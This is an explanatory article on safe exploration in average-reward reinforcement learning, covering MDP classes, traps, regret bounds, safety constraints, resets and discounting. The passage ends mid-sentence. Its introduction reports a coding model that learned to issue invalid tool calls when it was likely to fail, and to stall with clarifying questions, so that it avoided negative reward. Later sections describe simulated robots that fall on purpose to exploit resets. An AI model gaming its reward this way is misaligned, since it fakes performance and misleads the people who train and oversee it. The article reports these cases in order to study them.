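# Safe exploration in average-reward reinforcement learning

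## What is the problem of exploring safely without resets?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trying actions and receiving a numerical reward for what follows. Safe exploration is the problem of limiting the harm the agent does while it still knows too little to act well. Much reinforcement learning research uses games and simulators, where a failed attempt does no harm and a reset returns the agent to a starting point. The usual form of average-reward reinforcement learning has no resets. The agent learns in one unbroken run, each action changes the situation in which it takes the next one, and the goal is a high average reward per step in the long run.

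Some deployed agents already keep learning as they work. In 2021 the ride-hailing company Lyft began matching drivers with riders using an algorithm that updated itself from the outcomes of its own matches, the first documented case in that industry according to Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*. Each match moves a driver to another part of the city and so changes which matches are possible next, and nobody can return the drivers to their earlier positions and try again. Lyft ran extensive experiments before the global launch, and drivers then completed millions of additional rides a year. Lyft's engineers still wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult".

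In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe some of the difficulties that the company behind the code editor Cursor has met in training a coding model on the reactions of live users. The company releases a new version as often as every five hours. At first it discarded every example in which the model issued an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to issue invalid calls when it was likely to fail at a task, since it then received no negative reward. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The team noticed, changed the reward and released another version. That remedy works only if a later version can make up for the mistake. Liaw and Plaut (2025) point out in *Learning When Not to Learn* that a self-driving car cannot make up for a deadly crash by driving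 better afterwards.

An agent that avoids every action whose effects it does not know never finds out whether those actions are better or worse than the familiar ones, because it observes only the results of the actions it takes. People get around this problem with care and background knowledge. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) gives the example of a novice with a remote-controlled helicopter, who first lifts it barely off the ground and sets it down again, then tries out the controls only at heights from which it would land safely with the motor off. The novice does not know how the controls behave, but does know that a short drop will not damage the helicopter. Most of the theory of safe exploration concerns what can give an agent the equivalent of this knowledge about short drops.

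### A machine with two states

The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$, which gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of taking each action in each state.

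The example throughout is a small machine with two states, Cool and Hot. In Cool, the agent can choose "Slow" or "Fast". Slow earns 0.4 and keeps the machine Cool. Fast earns 1 and makes the machine Hot at the next step with probability 0.5. In Hot, every action earns 0, incurs a cost of 1 and returns the machine to Cool.

The average reward of a policy, or its gain, is the reward per step in the limit of an endless run:

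$$g^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_1=s\Big)$$

Replacing $r$ with the cost $c$ gives the average cost. An agent that always runs slow earns 0.4 per step at an average cost of 0. One that always runs fast overheats after half of its Cool steps and stays Hot for one step each time, so in the long run it spends two steps in Cool for every one in Hot. It earns an average of 2 every three steps, a gain of 2/3, at an average cost of 1/3.

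Gain says nothing about where the agent starts. The bias fills that gap. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the total amount by which the rewards from a given start run ahead of the gain or behind it:

$$h^\pi(s)=\lim_{T\to\infty}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-g^\pi(s_t)\big)\;\Big|\;s_1=s\Big)$$

(If the running total keeps oscillating, we use the limit of its average instead of its plain limit.) For the always-fast policy, the bias is 2/9 in Cool and −4/9 in Hot. The span is the gap between the largest and smallest bias, $\max_s h(s)-\min_s h(s)$, which is 2/3 here. An agent that finds the machine Hot instead of Cool therefore loses 2/3 of a unit of reward in total, and its long-run average reward stays the same.

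Regret measures what learning costs. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, compare the rewards that the agent collects in $T$ steps with the best possible gain $g^*$:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(T)=T g^*-\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t$$

If regret grows more slowly than $T$, the loss per step shrinks towards zero and the agent is learning. An agent that never leaves "slow" has a regret of about 267 after 1,000 steps and 2,667 after 10,000. Its loss per step stays at about 0.27, so complete caution fails by this measure.

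Costs need a measure of their own. A constrained MDP, or CMDP, adds a limit $\ell$ on the average cost, and $g^*$ becomes the gain of the best policy that respects it. Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, pair regret with a running total of the excess, which for a cost and a limit comes to:

$$\mathrm{Violation}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(c(s_t,a_t)-\ell\big)$$

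Suppose the limit for the machine is 0.2. The best policy is then to run fast in Cool with probability 0.5, which meets the limit exactly and earns 0.56 per step. An agent that ignores the limit and always runs fast has a regret of about −107 after 1,000 steps. Its regret is negative because it earns more than the best policy within the limit, so we can see that it broke the limit only from its violation, which is about 133. Steps below the limit count as negative in the violation sum, so a long cool period can offset a later hot one.

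### Whether a mistake can be undone

How much reward an agent can lose by making a mistake depends on which states it can reach afterwards. Researchers classify MDPs by which states can be reached from which others, and small changes to the machine produce an example of each class.

- In an *ergodic* MDP every policy keeps visiting every state. Picture the machine with a worse cooling system, so that even "slow" overheats it one time in ten: arrows run from Cool to Hot under both actions and from Hot back to Cool, and no policy can stay out of either state for good.
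- In a *communicating* MDP some policy leads from any state to any other, though a given policy may never go there. This is the original machine. "Fast" leads from Cool to Hot and Hot leads back, but an agent that always runs slow never sees Hot again once it has left it.
- In a *weakly communicating* MDP there may also be states that every policy eventually leaves for good. Add a state Crate, in which the machine arrives from the factory. One arrow leads from Crate to Cool under every action, and none leads back.
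- A *multichain* MDP is the general case. Give the machine a third action in Cool, "overdrive", which earns 1 and leads to a state Broken. The only arrow out of Broken leads back into it, and it earns 0 for ever.

Many papers also use an intermediate class, the unichain MDPs, in which every policy settles into a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, possibly after leaving other states for good. Ergodic MDPs are unichain, unichain MDPs are weakly communicating, and the multichain class contains them all (*Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, 2026). Communicating MDPs are also weakly communicating (*Concentration of Cumulative Reward in Markov Decision Processes*, 2024).

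Papers use the word "ergodic" in two senses. Moldovan and Abbeel call an MDP "ergodic" if a suitable policy leads from any state to any other, which most of the literature calls "communicating". Garcelon and colleagues, and Jaksch and colleagues, keep "ergodic" for the much stronger condition that every policy reaches every state. A reader who confuses the two senses will misjudge how much a theorem assumes. The original machine meets Moldovan and Abbeel's condition but not the stronger one.

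Jaksch and colleagues quantified the communicating condition with the diameter $D$. For each pair of states, some policy gets from one to the other in the fewest steps on average, and the diameter is the largest of these averages. For the machine it is 2, because getting from Cool to Hot takes two fast steps on average. A communicating MDP has a finite diameter, and when rewards lie between 0 and 1, the span of an optimal policy's bias is at most $D$. The agent can therefore try anything and get back within about $D$ steps, so each mistake loses only a bounded amount of reward.

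Once the machine has a Broken state, the diameter is infinite and no such bound exists. The best attainable gain is 2/3 from Cool and 0 from Broken. A trap is a state, like Broken, from which the agent can no longer achieve good long-run performance. In a multichain MDP, one trajectory also may not provide data from every part of the state space that matters, as *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) observes. The agent may therefore need several trajectories, but without resets it has only one.

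An irreversible move is not always bad, though. Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, construct an example with two states, the second of which gives slightly more reward than the first. One action in the first state leads to the second with a small probability, and no action leads back. The diameter is therefore infinite, but an agent can attain the same optimal gain from either state. An irreversible move is a trap only if it reduces the reward the agent can attain afterwards, and an agent that has never made the move cannot observe that loss.

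The agent also cannot check which class of MDP it is in. According to *On Convergence of Average-Reward Q-Learning in Weakly Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2024), testing whether an MDP is communicating is straightforward given the transition function, but the learner does not know that function, so someone has to assume the class. Liaw and Plaut find that nearly all the theory of sequential decision-making assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that every error is recoverable. In MDPs, this means assuming either that a reset follows each episode or that every state is reachable from every other. Behdin and colleagues argue that ergodicity and the ability to revisit states rarely hold once a system is in use. Moldovan and Abbeel write that most physical systems would break before the agent had explored a reasonable amount.

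### Four meanings of "safe"

Researchers have attached the word "safe" to quite different requirements, and a policy that meets one can fail another badly.

The CMDP limits average cost, which suits harms that are tolerable in small amounts. Yu and colleagues mention a wireless transmitter that has to save power while keeping its average delay below a bound. In that case, no single late packet matters. With a limit of 0.2, the coin-tossing policy for the machine is also safe in this sense, even though the machine overheats one step in five forever.

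Other applications cannot average in this way. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing down a safety constraint, among them a limit on every step:

$$\Pr_\pi\big(c(s_t,a_t)\le \ell\big)=1\quad\text{for every } t$$

The strict version, which limits the actual cost at every step, is associated with planetary exploration and medical treatment. With any limit below 1, the machine must never become Hot, so the agent must never run fast, and its gain falls from 0.56 to 0.4. A milder variant in the survey bounds the expected cost at each step. Even that excludes the coin-tossing policy, because if the machine starts Cool, the chance that it is Hot at the second step is 0.25, above the limit of 0.2, although the long-run average is exactly 0.2. The strict version also requires the agent to know more in advance.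 The cost arrives one step after the action that causes it, so the agent has to know that "fast" can overheat the machine before it has ever run fast. Under an average limit, the agent can learn this by running fast.

Moldovan and Abbeel instead require that the agent be able to return to a fixed home state if someone recalls it at a random time. A policy is safe at level δ, say 0.8, if some return policy would bring the agent home from wherever it is when recalled with probability at least δ, given what the agent believes about the transitions. In one of their examples, skiers follow this rule by refusing a slope into a valley with no lift. The constraint rules out permanent harm but allows recoverable harm. In the original machine, every policy is safe because Hot always leads back to Cool, so the agent may overheat the machine as often as it likes. When the third action, "overdrive", is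 available, the constraint rules it out as soon as the agent believes that it breaks the machine.

Garcelon and colleagues start from the situation of a company that already has a policy it can live with. Their constraint is that the learner must never fall far behind this baseline $\pi_b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\;\Big|\;\mu_t\Big)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\;\mathbb{E}\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i\;\Big|\;\pi_b\Big)\quad\text{for every } t$$

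Here $\mu_t$ is the sequence of policies that the learner has followed up to step $t$, and $\alpha$ is the shortfall that the company will accept. Suppose the baseline is always-slow and $\alpha=0.1$, so that the expected total must stay above 0.36 per step. An agent that starts in Cool and always runs fast satisfies this at every step while overheating a third of the time, because the constraint includes reward but not cost. "Overdrive" shows why looking one step ahead is not enough. An agent that takes it at once earns 1, which is more than the 0.36 due after one step and the 0.72 due after two, and then earns nothing. At the third step the required total is 1.08, and no later action can make up the difference. Garcelon and colleagues warn that an action can look safe on its own and still lead to a region where the agent can no longer meet the constraint.

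These requirements depend on how harm is modeled. Liaw and Plaut distinguish two approaches. One adds a constraint alongside the reward, while the other treats reward as the only objective and represents catastrophe within it, as a trap or an arbitrarily large negative reward. A separate constraint is practical because nobody has to state how much profit an injury is worth. But a limit on average cost in a communicating MDP doesn't represent catastrophe, because later steps can offset any step of violation.

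### Exploration that ignores harm

The standard way to explore in a communicating MDP is optimism, and the best-known optimistic algorithm is UCRL2, by Jaksch and colleagues. UCRL2 counts how often it has taken each action in each state and records what followed. From these data it estimates every reward and transition probability, with an error margin that shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the count. Among all MDPs that fit within the margins, it picks the one that offers the highest gain and finds a policy that nearly attains it. It follows that policy until its count for some state-action pair has doubled, then recomputes the estimates and the policy. The agent earns close to the best possible gain if the optimistic forecast was right, and otherwise collects data that narrow the margins. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret after $T$ steps is at most $34\,D S\sqrt{A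 T\log(T/\delta)}$ with probability at least $1-\delta$. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that for every algorithm there is some MDP with the same $S$, $A$ and $D$ on which the expected regret is at least $0.015\sqrt{D S A T}$, so growth with the square root of $T$ is unavoidable.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and its constants are large. For the two-state machine with $\delta=0.05$, the bound exceeds the greatest possible loss at a million steps, and at a hundred million it is about 0.09 per step. Bartlett and Tewari later tightened the guarantee by replacing the diameter with the span, though the learner must know an upper bound on the span to get the best rate. *Achieving Tractable Minimax Optimal Regret in Average Reward MDPs* (2024) gives a computationally efficient algorithm that reaches the optimal rate.

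None of these bounds measures harm. UCRL2 has no variable for cost, so on the original machine it learns to run fast and keeps overheating one step in three indefinitely, even though its regret is low. On the machine with a third action, "overdrive", it eventually does worse and breaks the machine. Before UCRL2 has tried overdrive, its error margins allow any outcome, even one where overdrive earns 1 at every step and the machine stays Cool. The more evidence it gathers that running fast earns only 2/3, the better overdrive looks, until UCRL2 tries it. One trial is enough to break the machine. The theorem is still true, but it doesn't apply to this machine because it assumes a finite diameter.

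As Liaw and Plaut put it, optimism in effect assumes that later gains can make up for early mistakes. Where that assumption fails, they recommend pessimism, which means preferring inaction to a risky action when evidence is limited. On this machine, a pessimistic agent would correctly avoid "overdrive". It would avoid "fast" for the same reason and lose 0.27 per step forever, unless it could learn from a source other than its own experience which of the two untried actions it could undo.

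## Why does it matter whether success is judged by episode or by long-run average?

Breaking the machine with "overdrive" is a disaster only if nobody replaces the machine, and in a simulator, a reset replaces it. How serious a mistake is therefore depends partly on how the designers divide up time and add up reward, which they usually do in one of three ways.

### Three ways to add up reward

In an episodic task, the run stops after $H$ steps, or earlier if the agent reaches a terminal state, and a reset then draws a new starting state. The agent maximises the expected total within one episode:

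$$J_{\text{ep}}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

Farrahi and Mahmood (2025) point out in *Learning Without Time-Based Embodiment Resets in Soft-Actor Critic* that the starting state of a new episode does not depend on where the last one ended. Success by episode means earning a high total reward from a fresh start, and nothing that happens after the last step counts toward that total. At the last step, "fast" and "overdrive" both earn 1, so the agent has no reason to prefer the action that leaves the machine intact.

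If the run never stops, the total can grow without limit and no longer tells good policies from bad ones. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, trace two remedies back to the 1960s and earlier. One is to divide the total by the number of steps, which gives the average reward. The other is to multiply the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is at least 0 and less than 1:

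$$J_\gamma(\pi)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ normalises the sum, so a constant reward of 1 scores 1, as it does under the average. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away has less than 0.005%.

Neither formula contains a reset, but Dewanto and Gallagher note that the discounted sum (before normalisation) equals the expected total reward of an agent that is shut down with probability $1-\gamma$ after each step, whatever it does. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that agent lasts 100 steps on average. Under discounting, success therefore means doing well soon after the start, and the result depends on where the agent starts. Under the average-reward objective, only the long-run reward rate counts, and the start has no weight.

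### A reset is a free repair

If each episode with the machine lasts 100 steps and the agent takes "overdrive" at the first step, it earns 1 in that episode instead of about 67, and the next episode begins with a working machine. The agent has lost about 66 units of reward and learned that "overdrive" is a bad idea. With rewards between 0 and 1, no mistake can lose more than the number of steps left in the episode, so regret bounds for episodic tasks need no assumption about which states are reachable from which. In a single run with no resets, the same mistake loses two-thirds of a unit at every later step, so the total loss keeps growing and reaches about 667,000 after a million steps.

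An agent that isn't penalized for resets may learn to rely on them. Farrahi and Mahmood trained Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that earns reward for moving forward and for staying upright. When it falls, the simulator instantly stands it up again at the starting point. They turned this into a continuing task, in which a fall was another step that ended with the robot upright, and used soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm. In most runs the continuing agent earned more per step than an episodic one. It dived forward, fell and got reset, because a dive is faster than a hop. Its total reward between resets stayed below 1,000, roughly what a robot gets for standing still. When Farrahi and Mahmood removed the reward for staying upright and subtracted 500 for each reset, the continuing agent learned to hop as well as the episodic one.

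Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, measured the same effect with several robots and algorithms. With a penalty of 10 per reset, a simulated humanoid trained by SAC on the continuing task received a reward of 8.0 per step, against 6.2 for one trained on episodes, but it needed about 164 resets in 10,000 steps, against 1.4. When they raised the penalty from 1 to 100 in a further test, the humanoid's resets fell from 215 to about 2. Its reward before subtracting the penalty hardly changed (7.64 against 7.61), so almost all of the falls under the lower penalty had gained it nothing. The higher penalty also reduced resets in most, but not all, of the other cases.

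Penalizing the agent for a reset works only where somebody can perform one. Outside a simulator, a reset also takes time, during which the agent can do nothing useful. *Leave no Trace* (2017) describes a way to reduce outside help by training a second policy to bring the agent back. People perform a "hard reset" only after that policy has failed $N$ times. A larger $N$ means fewer hard resets, but an agent that really is stuck stays stuck longer and learns nothing during that time.

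Resets also free agents from states that are merely unproductive. Wan and colleagues tested five tasks without resets and then with random resets, at rates between one in 100 and one in 10,000 steps. On a task in which a humanoid has to stand up from the floor, random resets tripled SAC's improvement over random behaviour. Without them, an agent trained by a different algorithm stayed in one low position for long periods even though it could leave. On a task of pushing an object to a target, resets made almost no difference. When Farrahi and Mahmood stopped resetting a simulated arm every 50 steps, it stood still or rested against its joint limit, and in most of ten runs it learned far more slowly or not at all. One remedy that worked was to make the policy more random whenever performance stagnated, which is harmless in a simulator but makes exploration less cautious.

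All these experiments assume that either the robot or a reset can undo every mistake. Wan and colleagues chose reset-free tasks in which the robot could always recover, and they let one robot's legs move farther so that it could turn itself back over. They left Hopper out of that group because it cannot stand up after a fall. Farrahi and Mahmood removed the resets that follow a timer but kept those that follow a fall.

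Even without resets, there are two ways to score a learner, which *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares on a set of robot tasks. One is the return that the current policy would earn if deployed from a standard start. The other is the average reward that the agent has earned so far. Agents that did well on average reward did not reliably do well on deployment return. The difference matters for safe exploration because harm done during learning counts only toward the average reward.

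### Harm that comes late and harm that comes early

Designers face the same choice when they add up costs. Wachi and colleagues count a limit on expected cumulative cost, with a discount factor of its own, among the most popular safety constraints. Imagine that the machine has a stock of coolant that lasts 300 steps. Until then a certain policy does no harm, and afterwards it incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Its normalised discounted cost at 0.99 is:

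$$(1-0.99)\sum_{t=300}^{\infty}0.99^t \;=\; 0.99^{300}\;\approx\;0.049$$

The policy meets a limit of 5%, although its long-run average cost is 1, the worst possible. A higher discount factor only lengthens the harmless period needed to meet the limit. At 0.999, that period is 2,995 steps instead of 299.

*ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024), which presents an algorithm for limits on average cost, rejects discounted limits partly because they encourage the search for policies that are safe only in the short term. Yu and colleagues likewise warn that a bound on discounted cost need not bound the long-run average. The problem can arise when a limit on the average is converted into a discounted one. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) aimed to allow dangerous actions in at most 10% of steps, and divided 0.1 by $1-0.99$ to get a discounted limit of 10. This conversion is correct if dangerous actions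 are spread evenly over time, as the paper assumed. But a policy can also meet the limit by being harmless for 230 steps and dangerous at every step from then on.

A discount factor close enough to 1 would catch the coolant policy. When a policy has the same average cost from every state, its normalised discounted cost differs from that average by at most $(1-\gamma)$ times the span of its bias, computed from costs instead of rewards. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025) relies on an error term of this kind to carry a constraint over from the discounted problem to the average one. The coolant policy has a span of 300, so bringing the difference down to 0.01 requires a discount factor of about 0.99997, and the designer can't choose that value without already knowing how late the harm can come.

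The average has the opposite weakness. It ignores anything gathered in finite time, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) note in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. A policy that does harm at each of its first 1,000 steps and never again has an average cost of 0.1 after 10,000 steps, 0.001 after a million, and 0 in the limit. The table compares this policy with the coolant policy and with one that causes a single disaster at the first step.

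| Policy | Discounted cost (0.99, normalised) | Long-run average cost | Violation of a 0.05 limit after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless for 300 steps, then always harmful | 0.049 | 1 | 9,200 |
| Harmful for 1,000 steps, then always harmless | 1.00 | 0 | 500 |
| One disaster at the first step | 0.01 | 0 | −499 |

The single disaster passes every test in the table. The average-reward objective penalises it only if it also lowers all later reward. Breaking the machine does that, but injuring a bystander and carrying on with the job does not, so the objective does not by itself penalise harm to others.

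A designer can use a limit on average cost to limit the probability of a disaster. To do this, the designer adds to the state a permanent record of whether a disaster has happened, and charges a cost of 1 at every step once it has. The expected average cost then equals the probability that a disaster ever happens. But no action can erase the record, so the MDP is no longer communicating, and theorems that require a communicating MDP no longer apply.

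Researchers usually measure harm that falls short of disaster over a finite time, as in the last column and in algorithms with violation bounds. Garcelon and colleagues considered several such measures before choosing their rule that the learner must never fall far behind a baseline policy. They first rejected comparing gains, because a policy's total reward by step $t$ can be very different from $t$ times its gain. Comparing the rewards actually received was too strict, because bad luck can make even the best policy fail. Averaging over everything the learner might have done would be fair, but nobody can estimate that average from a single run. Their final rule avoids all three problems by using only the policies that the learner did follow.

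Episodes of fixed length make this rule much easier to apply. Each episode starts from the same state, so the learner just adds up the values of the policies it has used and compares the total with the baseline's. An episode spent on the baseline always adds some margin for later experiments. In an unbroken run, following the baseline may not add any, because the learner may have reached a state from which even the baseline does badly.

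### Should a continuing agent discount at all?

*Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (Naik, Shariff and colleagues, 2019) argues that discounting should not be used to define the agent's goal. A policy is optimal under discounting if it does at least as well as every other policy from every state. Such a policy exists when the agent can store a separate choice for each state. Large problems need function approximation, in which a neural network or similar model represents the policy with far fewer parameters than there are states. Of the policies the network can represent, one may be better from some states and another from others, and the definition does not settle which is best. The average reward gives each policy a single number, so there is always a best policy.

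A defender of discounting could get a single number by weighting the states. If the weights are the probabilities of starting in each state, Naik and colleagues reply that a long-lived agent may never see its starting states again. If the weights $d_\pi(s)$ are the shares of time that the agent spends in each state, the discount factor has no effect:

$$(1-\gamma)\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big(\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\;\Big|\;s_0=s\Big)\;=\;\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s)$$

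Here $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward in state $s$ under the policy, and the right-hand side is the average reward. The identity also holds for costs. The coolant policy looked safe because we judged it by its discounted cost from the first step, but that cost is 1 in the states where the policy spends nearly all its time.

The case for discounting is mainly mathematical. Dewanto and Gallagher list three advantages. Discounted theory holds for every class of MDP, whereas average-reward methods need an assumption about the class. Discounting also makes value iteration converge. This method repeatedly recomputes each state's value from those of its possible next states, and with a discount, each round shrinks the gap between any two sets of estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size. Without a discount, the basic method may never converge. Finally, a shorter horizon makes estimates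 less noisy but introduces some bias. Some problems also have a real discount rate, such as interest on money.

Naik and colleagues answer that average-reward algorithms exist and work. Discounted theory's coverage of more classes of MDP is also less helpful for safety than it sounds. The theory can cover MDPs with traps because a trap reduces discounted reward by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ units, or 100 units at $\gamma = 0.99$. Discounting therefore limits the calculated loss much as a reset after 100 steps would, but the real machine stays broken.

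Many researchers therefore treat discounting as an approximation. As the discount factor tends to 1, the normalised discounted reward of any fixed policy tends to its average reward, a classical result restated in *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021). It is hard to know how close to 1 the discount factor must be. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Weakly Communicating and General Average Reward MDPs* (2024) reports a method that uses $\gamma=1-\varepsilon/H$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error the designer accepts and $H$ here is the span of the optimal policy's bias. This method works for weakly communicating MDPs if the span is known.

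Grand-Clément and Petrik proved, without the assumption about the class, that every finite MDP, including those with traps, has a threshold below 1 such that any policy that is optimal for a discount factor above it is also optimal on average. They also gave a formula that bounds the threshold, using the number of states and the precision of the probabilities and rewards. For our two-state machine, the formula requires a discount factor within about $4\times10^{-23}$ of 1, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1, even though "fast" is the best action on that machine at every discount factor. The bound covers the worst case and is probably far too conservative, but a learner that does not know the transitions can't tell how much lower its discount factor could safely be.

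High discount factors also make learning harder. On the always-fast machine, the discounted totals from Cool and Hot are 66.9 and 66.2 with a discount of 0.99, and 666.9 and 666.2 with a discount of 0.999. The agent needs only the difference between them, which stays at about 0.67, and a small relative error in a large total can hide it. Wan and colleagues found that moving from 0.99 to 0.999 worsened performance for most combinations of task and algorithm. For the humanoid with resets after falls, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their improvement over random behaviour. Some combinations improved, including two algorithms on a swimming task that improved roughly sevenfold or more. Subtracting an estimate of the average reward from every reward helped across most tasks and reduced the decline at high discount factors, but did not eliminate it.

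That technique mixes the two approaches, and much of the dispute disappears if we separate the goal from the method. Naik and colleagues accept a discount factor as a tuning parameter inside an algorithm that maximises average reward, but they object to making it part of the goal.

The distinction matters most where an agent explores at random near a trap. On the machine with a third action, suppose the agent runs fast but tries "overdrive" once in 10,000 Cool steps. It eventually breaks the machine, so its gain is 0 instead of 2/3, but its discounted reward with a discount factor of 0.99 falls by less than 1%. Grand-Clément and Petrik mention such jumps in gain as a drawback of the average, because algorithms that improve a policy in small steps need an objective that changes smoothly. Here, though, the jump is accurate, because an agent that keeps exploring this way forever is certain to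 take the irreversible action, however small its probability at each step.

### Exploration within and across episodes

Some researchers have questioned whether episodes belong in the definition of safe exploration. *Exploring safe exploration*, by Evan Hubinger, uses Rohin Shah's terms to distinguish within-episode from across-episode exploration. An agent explores within an episode when it gathers information it can use before the episode ends, such as by looking behind a door for the exit. The episode's reward already encourages this. An agent explores across episodes when it tries something that is useful only in later ones. The current episode's reward doesn't encourage this, so designers have to add an incentive, which may lead the agent to act against its interest in the current episode.

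Hubinger argued that research on safe exploration is about making exploration across episodes less damaging. He found the usual definition, avoiding accidental mistakes, unclear because it is hard to say what counts as an accident for a model that may have no intentions. Shah replied that machine learning currently uses that definition and that it makes sense from the engineer's point of view. For example, an engineer may want to train a self-driving car without a single collision, and can use what engineers know about cars to guide the training. Shah asked for a situation that would count under one definition but not the other. Hubinger offered none because he thought "accidental mistake" had too many conflicting meanings.

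Alex Ray, posting as Aray, had worked on Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks for testing safe exploration. Ray expected episode boundaries to become obsolete, since people learn without them, and expected the two kinds of exploration to merge. Hubinger largely agreed but wanted to keep a related distinction that would remain even without episodes, between exploration that the training objective rewards and exploration that it does not.

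In online learning, the agent learns while it does its job, so the losses and gains from an experiment fall within the same run. How much exploration is worthwhile then depends on the objective. Suppose that a trial loses 1 unit of reward and raises the reward by 0.001 at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the improvement is worth only 0.1, so the trial is not worthwhile. Under the long-run average, it is worthwhile, and would be even if it lost a million units. Because temporary losses do not affect the long-run average, this objective encourages exploration but also permits any amount of temporary harm.

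Another participant in the discussion suggested treating all the episodes as one decision process and judging the learner by its regret. If a catastrophe can outweigh everything else in the total reward, a learner must be safe to have low regret.

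## Can an agent explore safely if it knows nothing in advance?

No algorithm can guarantee low regret if the agent knows nothing about its surroundings and there may be a trap nearby. A single decision, usually called the "Heaven or Hell" problem, is enough to prove this. A version of it appears in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, an early work on agents meant to learn in any computable environment.

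### One choice in two possible worlds

The agent starts in a state with two actions, Left and Right, and has tried neither. Both earn nothing on the first step, but one leads to Heaven, where the agent earns 1 at every step forever, and the other leads to Hell, where it earns 0 forever. Left leads to Heaven in world A and to Hell in world B.

Before the agent chooses, it observes exactly the same things in both worlds, so it picks Left with the same probability $p$ in both. The best policy earns $T-1$ over $T$ steps. The agent's expected regret is therefore:

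$$\mathrm{Regret}_A(T)=(1-p)(T-1),\qquad \mathrm{Regret}_B(T)=p\,(T-1)$$

The two expected losses add up to $T-1$, so at least one of them is $(T-1)/2$ or more. A fair coin toss makes both equal to $(T-1)/2$, and any other value of $p$ makes the loss larger in one of the worlds. Over a million steps, the agent's expected loss is at least about 500,000 in one world or the other. The loss per step stays near one half however long the agent runs. More computing power would not help, because the agent gets its first useful observation only after the choice is final.

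Many real agents could also avoid the choice and keep doing something familiar. Suppose the machine can only run slow, which earns 0.4 per step, and has an unlabelled lever. Pulling the lever either upgrades the machine, so that it earns 1 per step from then on, or breaks it, so that it earns 0. Let $n$ be the expected number of steps, out of $T$, before the agent pulls the lever, with $n=T$ if it never does. Again, $n$ is the same in both worlds. The expected regret is $0.6\,n$ if the lever upgrades the machine and $0.4\,(T-n)$ if it breaks it.

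An agent loses 0.6 per step in the first world if it never pulls the lever, and 0.4 per step in the second if it pulls it at once. The best compromise is $n=0.4\,T$, which the agent can achieve by pulling the lever at once with probability 0.6 and otherwise never pulling it. This gives a regret of $0.24\,T$ in both worlds. A familiar action reduces the loss, but the loss still grows in proportion to $T$. The agent also needs to know that the familiar action is safe, and an agent that knows nothing in advance doesn't know this.

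### Why optimistic agents enter traps

An optimistic agent treats both untried actions as if they led to Heaven and picks one, just as UCRL2 eventually tries "overdrive". Kosoy (2019) observes in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms designed to learn in sufficiently general environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

Exploring less and less often does not solve the problem. Suppose an agent stands next to a trap and tries the unfamiliar action with probability $1/(t+1)$ at step $t$. The probability that it has still not tried the action after $T$ steps is

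$$\frac12\cdot\frac23\cdot\frac34\cdots\frac{T}{T+1}=\frac{1}{T+1},$$

which tends to zero. If the probability falls faster, as $1/(t+1)^2$, the agent has an even chance of never trying the action at all. It then stays out of the trap in half of its runs. But if the same action leads to Heaven, it also misses Heaven in half of its runs. An exploration schedule that is certain to find every good action is, for the same reason, certain to find every trap.

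### A theorem about agents that try everything

Regret compares the agent with a policy that chose correctly from the start. *Asymptotic optimality* is a weaker standard, which requires only that the agent eventually do as well as is possible from wherever it has ended up. An agent in Hell meets this standard, because no policy could do better from there. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves that even an agent built to this standard is in danger.

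Their setting is broader than MDPs. The next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, as long as a computer program could calculate their probabilities, and there are no resets. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. The value $V^\pi(h)$ is the discounted reward that policy $\pi$ can expect after history $h$, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment,

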